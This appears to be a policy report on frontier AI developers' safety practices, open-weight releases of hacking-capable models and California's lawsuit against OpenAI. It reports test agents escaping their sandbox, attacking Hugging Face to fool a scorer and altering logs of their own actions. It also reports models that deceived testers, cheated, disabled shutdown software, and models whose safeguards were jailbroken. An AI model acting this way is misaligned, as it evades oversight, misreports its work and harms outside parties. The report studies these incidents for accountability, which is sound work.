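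The higher figure matters more for a model with open weights, because DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers and don't apply to downloaded copies of V4 Pro. The assessment appeared in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model and too late to affect that decision. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar results from a Chinese safety group, which found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

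DeepSeek has since addressed part of this problem. On December 3 it published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. The company will test every model it plans to release with open weights without the filters, for cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will approve the online service and the downloadable weights separately. For each danger it will also place the model in one of three tiers, as 刘 describes:

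- **L1:** less capable than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** at least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones. Release requires further analysis, stricter safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3:** at least as capable as the leading closed models. DeepSeek must also show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its red lines, the limits it has said it will not cross.

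The policy fills the gap that earned DeepSeek an F for its framework in July, and it covers the right version of the model. But its tiers measure a model against whatever else is available, so the accepted level of risk can rise over time. The same hacking ability could put one model in L2 this year and a similar one in L1 next year, if another company has released something better by then. It is not yet clear whether the ethics committee will refuse a release. Its members, at least seven of them, are DeepSeek managers and staff, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need.

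### What the public evidence leaves out

Some companies test more than they publish. In 2025, DIGITIMES repeated a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of severe risks, though the newspaper's sources were anonymous and nobody disclosed the scope or results. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singaporean nonprofit on AI governance, contrasted this with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Chinese companies may fear that bad results would alarm regulators and customers. If so, how much a company publishes depends partly on what it gains by publishing, not just on how careful it is.

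Companies may also give regulators safety information that they don't publish. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Mistral has signed, so it may have a framework that the index's reviewers didn't see. If it does, the F understates its precautions, but that wouldn't excuse its failure to publish a framework after promising to do so in Seoul.

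CAICT, a Chinese research institute affiliated with the government, has run safety evaluations since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists tests of AI smartphones, coding models and the platforms that companies use to develop models. Reviewers who read only English could miss this work. The Future of Life Institute tried to reduce this problem by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each subject. But a certificate for a secure smartphone is little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so the amount of official testing in China is a poor guide to precautions against severe risks.

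*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that Chinese companies are hiding much of this work. Graylin spoke to people from Chinese AI companies at a conference in Shanghai in July and found that they generally treat safety as a matter of obeying regulations. The regulators care most about information security and politically sensitive content. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. These are one visitor's impressions, from before Tencent and DeepSeek published their assessments, but they suggest companies that said nothing had often done little.

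The reviewers' priorities also affect the grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its indicators include whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could reasonably oppose the ban and still test its models well. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they could matter in a close case. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain and one works in China. SaferAI discloses that it has a conflict of interest too, because it helped G42 write the framework that came third.

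Assessors with different priorities can rank the same companies in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework described threats and monitoring in more detail. The Future of Life Institute placed Google well ahead of Meta, partly because of Google's safety research and testing, which Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out.

A good framework also doesn't prove good conduct. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Someone who read only the final version would not know that the company had passed a limit it had proposed for itself.

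A company such as DeepSeek or Mistral may be more careful than it looks if it runs tests it doesn't publish, and other companies may look careful because of promises they don't keep. Both could make the gap between the leading American companies and the rest seem wider than it is. Outsiders can't tell by how much without auditors who have access to the companies' records, which almost none of the companies now allow.

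### How large a gap is gross

Leaving out one listed precaution is seldom a gross departure from careful conduct. A company that hasn't published a whistleblowing policy may have a good private one. A framework without numbers is hard to enforce, but the people who follow it may still make sensible decisions.

Omitting a precaution is a gross failure when the precaution would address a severe danger that the model probably poses, and would be a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. The case is stronger if a comparable company already takes the precaution, because it is then hard to claim that no company could have done so. The critic must also check that the developer didn't take an equivalent precaution instead.

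Releasing a model without testing it for hacking, when it is about as good at hacking as one that rivals have restricted, is a gross departure from careful practice in any country. So is testing the model, finding the danger and launching without any safeguard against it. A company that publishes open weights after testing only the filtered version makes a similar mistake, because it hasn't tested what it is releasing. Testing a week late, or relying on a decent internal team when the company could have hired outsiders, is usually a lesser fault.

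Whether development is reckless depends on the model's capabilities as well as the company's precautions. Mistral has the lowest score in the index, but its models seem to trail the leaders, so a missing test probably matters less than it would for a frontier model. That will change if its models catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic take more precautions than the others, but they also build some of the most capable models, so coming top of the index doesn't show that their precautions are sufficient.

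OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model was finished only after staff had already used the model widely inside the company. This would be a minor lapse with a weak model, but an agent that can break into other people's computers could easily cause its first accident while staff are using it, and the company could have prevented that accident by finishing the tests first. No other company disclosed whether outside testing was finished before broad internal use, so others may do the same or worse.

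American chip restrictions give Chinese companies an excuse for doing less safety testing that most American companies lack. Several people told Graylin that the restrictions leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests, and that companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. The restrictions do make testing harder, and the standard for recklessness takes into account how burdensome a precaution is. But a developer chooses how to divide its computing power between training and testing. If it can't test for a dangerous ability, it should hold back the model that may have it, just as a haulage company that can't afford working brakes should keep its lorries off the road.

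Of the companies in the index, xAI and DeepSeek come closest to a gross departure on the evidence available in mid-2026. Both had models much nearer the frontier than Mistral's. The reviewers found large gaps in xAI's tests, no procedure connecting the results to release decisions, and nobody with clear authority to make those decisions. DeepSeek had released powerful models that anyone could download, but had published no framework and almost no test results. Either company could answer the charge by producing adequate test records from before its releases. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold those records from everyone, because the company could show them to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

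## Decisions to release, restrict or withhold a model

A developer can fix most weak precautions later by adding a filter, repeating a test or cutting off a customer. Once it publishes a model's weights, it loses nearly all of those options. So the choice of who gets a model, and in what form, affects every other precaution.

### What a developer can take back

| Release policy | Who can use the model | What the developer can still change |
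|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Nearly everything, including shutting the model down |
| Selected partners | Organisations it has vetted | Each partner's access, and what the model will do for them |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone, through the company's servers | Filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Future versions only |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains which safeguards a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Monitoring, filters and bans don't work on a copy running on somebody else's computer. The model's training to refuse harmful requests stays with the weights, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily.

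Suppose a model has an unnoticed ability that lets criminals do $10 million of damage a month, and its developer discovers this after one month. If the model is closed, the developer can block the ability and the damage stops at $10 million. If the weights are public and criminals use their copies for two years, the damage reaches $240 million. The expected loss would then be the same only if the open model were 24 times less likely to have such an ability. Real damage would probably fall as defenders adapted, but a developer would still need more confidence in a model's safety before releasing it openly.

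Closed releases aren't fully reversible either. Withdrawing a model doesn't repair a network it has already helped someone destroy. Rivals can also distil some of a model's abilities. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If someone steals the weights, the theft is in effect an open release that the developer didn't choose.

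### Seven decisions compared

| Model | Developer | What the developer knew | What it did | What it could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | It could build complete cyberattacks | Gave it to vetted defenders | Access |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | Similar abilities without its safeguards | Released it with safeguards | Access and safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI (US) | It deceived testers and exceeded its tasks | Cancelled the release | No public release to reverse |
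| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Hacking ability had grown unexpectedly fast | Delayed, then published the weights | Nothing once the weights were out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | It scored 90.5% on a hacking test | Reduced the ability, then published the weights | Nothing once the weights were out |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | Not public | Kept the weights closed | Access and safeguards |
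| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | Test results not public | Released it without a system card | Access and safeguards |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). The company considered it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) entirely on its own. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

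In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It reserved Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, for vetted organisations, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Releasing in stages gave defenders a head start and let Anthropic stop at each stage. But Anthropic also chose who got it, and volunteers who maintain free software may need a head start as much as large companies do.

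On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that during internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so these failures affected the ability it wanted to sell.

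The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acts on what it learns, even at a commercial cost. The cancellation protected customers, but it would do less to protect anyone else if staff kept using the model with internet access.

### Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's reduced model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The company built it by further training the model behind its previous release, GLM-5.2, mainly to improve its programming. Z.ai wrote in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but much lower on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

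The company first shared the model with selected partners and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security checks. It added filters and monitoring, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

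The delay could have helped partners repair their software, and it gave Z.ai time to reconsider. But of the protections Z.ai described, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Some of these may be repeat downloads by the same person, but the number shows why nobody could recall the copies.

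A staged release is a precaution only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. Two weeks might be long enough to find an obvious problem, but it is very little time to repair flaws across hospitals, banks and small businesses, many of which would not have been among the partners.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This precaution stays in place when people download the model. Restoring the lost ability requires further training, with suitable data, skill and computing power, and is usually much harder than removing a refusal.

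The reduction was modest, though, from the 90.5% the new model would have scored without the change to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the increase. But the change doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in a long attack where every step has to work.

Moonshot announced the change on October 24 and promised to release the weights by November 4. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praised the company's frank account of how it had measured and reduced the ability, but noted that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights were released. An independent test before the release would have been more useful than one afterwards, because Moonshot could still have changed its plans.

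### Closed models without much evidence

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November and kept its weights closed. It may have done so to charge for the model rather than for safety, since the House Homeland Security Committee had concluded that China's open-weight strategy was entering a "monetization phase". Whatever its motive, if Alibaba monitors how the model is used, it can block any criminals it finds using it.

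xAI kept the same power over Grok 4 when it released the model in July 2025 without a system card. Because the weights were closed too, outsiders could neither read about its safety tests nor run their own on an unfiltered copy. In January 2026 xAI's image tool caused an outcry after people used it to make sexual images of real people. xAI could restrict the tool, and did, but it could not remove every copy of the images or undo the distress they caused. Being able to withdraw a product is of limited value to the people harmed before the company acts.

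### What tests found about safeguards on open models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST announced CAISI's results for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

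Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. They repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both with and without the jailbreak. The testers then gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits, without stating a malicious purpose, and let it take up to 300 turns on each. It never refused these tasks, so a criminal could apparently get help just by leaving out the motive.

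CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not how accurate the answers were, so it can't show whether they would help anyone make a weapon.

In the same month CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task:

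- **Building exploits.** ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **Attacking a network.** The testers built an imitation company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

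Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean the model could break into a bank's well-defended network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

GLM-5.3 appeared three weeks later and was considerably stronger. CAISI reported on September 17 that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, ran 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model,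 according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke instructions and sometimes cheated to reach the right answer (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). This behavior is a danger even to honest users, particularly those who run the model as an unmonitored agent.

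### Whether the testers are biased

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Anthropic competes directly with Z.ai. In 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Chinese introduction to a translated American think-tank report argued that talk of security threats ultimately serves to lobby the US government to suppress China.

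The measurements of hacking ability give little support to this suspicion. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench was 24.4%, slightly higher than CAISI's 21.4%, so the American testers did not exaggerate the danger. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai's figures show a similar increase. CAISI also published results that favoured the Chinese company, including that none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent.

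In July 2025 CAICT, an institute affiliated with the Chinese government, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and rated only four below medium risk, according to ChinAI. CAICT didn't name the models in most of its results, so customers can't tell which ones to avoid.

The comparisons of safeguards are easier to criticise. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai uses on its own service. Testing downloaded weights is the right way to find out what a criminal with a copy could do, but a poor way to compare how careful Z.ai and Anthropic are with paying customers. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results.

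All the American models in those safeguard tests were closed, so the results can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. CAISI could separate the two by running the same tests on an American open model, such as Amazon's Ergo. The tests also favored Z.ai in one respect, because CAISI left the model's refusals in place although an attacker could have removed them.

### The case for open weights

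Open weights made much of this testing possible. Researchers in several countries could examine GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not stop them from publishing their findings. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights.

Open models also benefit their users. A hospital can adapt one to its own work and run it on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. No company can later change or withdraw the model, but this also makes a dangerous open model hard to deal with.

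Defenders sometimes need an open model because the safeguards on closed ones block their work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's test agents after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, Axios reported. Z.ai argued more generally that small security teams and maintainers of free software should not have to depend on a few closed companies for protection.

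Open weights also limit the power those companies and their governments have over everyone else. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens. A business abroad that had built its products on Fable 5 would have had good reason to want a model that the US government could not block it from using.

The House Homeland Security Committee worries about American dependence on Chinese models. It compared them to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. It also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. These are reasons for a buyer to be careful, but they don't show that the developer was reckless, since even a safe model could make a country dependent.

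Supporters of open weights also argue that the marginal risk is small. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without advanced models, which were often expensive and hard to get. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be out of proportion to the threat, noting that Kimi K3 failed to take over any target on ExploitBench.

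### The case against

That evidence went out of date quickly. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the imitation network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for about half the price. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, so it wouldn't need to be reliable.

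Comparing an open model only with the best closed one can be misleading. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do, however far they are behind the frontier. Joshua Saxe makes a related point about access in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He describes criminals directing teams of hacking agents on private computers, where no company could see them. Mythos was better at hacking, but Anthropic knew who was using it.

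Closed models can also be misused, because people find ways past their safeguards. But when Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can block it for every user, whereas Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.3 that other people control.

The two sides disagree most about whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. AISI found that the open models best at hacking matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If defenders repair their systems in that time, an open release may do little harm, and may help those who had no access before. But if most organisations take a year to install repairs, it gives attackers months of easy targets. The gap will matter less for software that updates itself, like a web browser, than for old equipment in a factory or clinic.

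One compromise is to publish weights that are good at programming and medicine, and offer the strongest hacking abilities only to verified users through a service the developer controls. Moonshot's change to Kimi K3.1 Pro was a step in this direction. This solution is imperfect because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skills as finding one to attack, so removing too much would make the model worse for defenders.

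### When a release is reckless

An open release is reckless if the developer knows, or has facts that make it obvious, that people could use the model without its safeguards to cause severe harm, and if waiting, reducing the dangerous ability or keeping the model closed would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The relevant tests are therefore those run with both the model's refusals and its filters removed.

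By this standard, the case against Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July is fairly weak. The model's safeguards barely worked, but government testers had found its hacking ability far below the frontier and published their results before the weights were released. Moonshot could reasonably have concluded that the added danger was limited. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company knew the risk was greater and took a lasting precaution. It remains unclear why it considered a score of 81% acceptable but not 90.5%.

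Of the open releases compared here, GLM-5.3 has the strongest case for being called reckless. Z.ai knew that the model was better at hacking than it had expected, and that it would lose control of the copies. It could have kept the weights closed for a few more months while defenders prepared, or reduced the model's hacking ability first, as Moonshot did two months later. In its favour, Z.ai delayed the release, worked with security partners and had a serious reason for wanting defenders to have the model. Whether it was reckless depends largely on what its checks found. If Z.ai tested the model with its refusals removed and had good grounds to think defenders could cope, it may have made a defensible mistake. If it tested only the version with safeguards, or saw that they were easy to bypass and published anyway, the charge of recklessness would be hard to answer.

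The same rule applies to open models from Amazon in the United States and Mistral in France, though a model well behind the frontier may need only modest tests.

A closed release can be reckless too. Typically, a company would know that its model can help with serious attacks and still offer it to the public with filters it has seen fail. It would be just as bad to rely on being able to withdraw the model while doing little to detect misuse, or to leave the weights where a competent thief could copy them. A popular closed service may also reach far more people on its first day than an open model that requires expensive computers.

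Developers of closed models have less excuse for delay, because they can still act after release. If xAI's tests of Grok 4 had shown a severe danger, the company could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model at any time. Each day it left the model unchanged, it would have been choosing again to run the risk, with more evidence than before. Z.ai could not undo its release of GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights, so critics should judge that decision by what the company knew on the day it published them.

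## Danger during testing: California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. OpenAI, Hugging Face and two outside research groups have published accounts of the incident, and California sued OpenAI in November. Outsiders therefore have unusually good evidence of what a developer knew and when.

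### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards its public models carry, to measure everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They exchanged notes on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not intended, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

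OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. They found that 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 17,600 separate actions (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories.

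Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and told law enforcement. On July 16 it announced the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its own data was safe.

By July 19 the agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and a security alert there finally led the company to investigate. It linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20, a week after the attack ended, and told the public on July 21.

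Hugging Face didn't accuse anyone of malice. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers without doing the work, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Some also altered the records of their own actions. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

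### The warnings OpenAI missed

In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI dated the warnings it had received:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test and advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
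- **July 5.** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened the restrictions.
- **July 7.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

In the report, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary published alongside it, OpenAI wrote "should have", which comes much closer to admitting negligence. OpenAI also said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

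### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

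A complaint is one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. But OpenAI has already conceded several of the underlying facts.

| Subject | OpenAI's public account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Staff saw several from late May onwards and let testing continue | OpenAI "ignored or missed" them because it prioritised growth |
| Monitoring | Its monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these tests | OpenAI broke its own safety framework and misled the public |
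| Discovery | Its own alert on July 19 led it to the agents | By OpenAI's own account, it learned of the problem from Hugging Face |
| Other incidents | It has published a log of 28 | It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times |
| Cooperation | It has worked constructively with the attorney general | It obstructed the investigation |

The figure of 80 comes from California's account of what OpenAI told it in private. OpenAI did not dispute the number in the reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the people and organisations affected include government bodies, a law enforcement agency, schools and small businesses, none of them named.

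The total of 80 failures doesn't show what OpenAI knew in early July, because it includes the Hugging Face attack and others that OpenAI and outsiders discovered only afterwards. It is also unclear how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would suggest that the company had lost control, while 80 in ten million might mean that it was looking hard for rare problems.

California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Companies often contest how much a subpoena covers, sometimes with good reason. Withholding records in October can stop outsiders from finding out whether a decision in July was reckless, though it can't make that decision reckless.

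California's complaint about missing safeguards is weaker than its complaint about monitoring. Bonta objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections during experiments. Testers often have good reason to work without those protections, but they can still monitor the model when they do.

### Why California doesn't need to prove recklessness

The Record ran Smalley's article under a headline about "deception and recklessness", and Bonta later wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Disregarding red flags is close to the legal definition of recklessness, but California can win without proving recklessness.

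California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company can break this law by making statements that are likely to deceive the public, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. For example, OpenAI promised continuous monitoring in its safety framework. If it didn't provide that monitoring, California could argue that the promise was misleading, and wouldn't have to show what any executive was thinking.

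The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. Courts weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, so the claim overlaps with the questions about the size of the risk and the reason for taking it. The defendant's knowledge can matter too. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. But the state doesn't have to prove a gross departure from careful conduct.

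California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of money gained through them, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count each misleading statement, or each person who saw one, and reach a far larger sum. The order would probably matter more.

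So the outcome of California's case wouldn't settle whether OpenAI was reckless. In a separate suit over ChatGPT, Florida's Attorney General does accuse Sam Altman of "reckless and willful" conduct and wants to hold him personally liable.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the prototype, moved staff to security work and paused one stage of training for its newest models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. California points to a later pause, which OpenAI announced on September 25 and ended six days later, on October 1. What OpenAI fixed during that short pause matters more than how long it lasted.

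Two of the new rules deal directly with what went wrong. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved in the attack. When a severe alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

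OpenAI also agreed to let outside organisations place staff inside the company. On November 16, the day California sued, it named four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he also thought the evaluators were credible and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. Evaluators can examine a set of tests in six weeks, but they can't find out in that time whether staff will stop the next test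 that goes wrong.

These repairs show that better precautions were possible. Like repairs after any accident, they don't prove that the company was at fault before it.

### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It has a point about consistency, since Anthropic is also based in San Francisco and had found three cases in which Claude entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems too. But other developers' mistakes don't excuse OpenAI's, just as the owner of the T.J. Hooper wasn't excused because other tug owners also lacked radios.

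The incidents also differ in how much they reveal about the developer. Some began with a simple mistake. On July 29 the testing company Irregular ran a hacking exercise for OpenAI on a system it had accidentally connected to the internet. The exercise's made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one (Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies blamed their incidents largely on minor errors that left internet access open and on tasks that were too hard.

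In other cases, agents misused web access that the developer had given them. One group of OpenAI agents used a little-known German wiki as a message board. The company needed to monitor what the agents did online. A stronger barrier around the test environment would not have helped, because they didn't have to break out of it to reach the wiki.

The Hugging Face attack is worse than either kind on the evidence so far, because the agents got past a barrier, staff repaired it, and the agents got past it again within days. Another OpenAI incident may have involved more sensitive information. An agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Whether that incident counts heavily against OpenAI depends on when it happened, because it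 might have been an unforeseen accident before July, but the company could hardly have called it a surprise afterwards.

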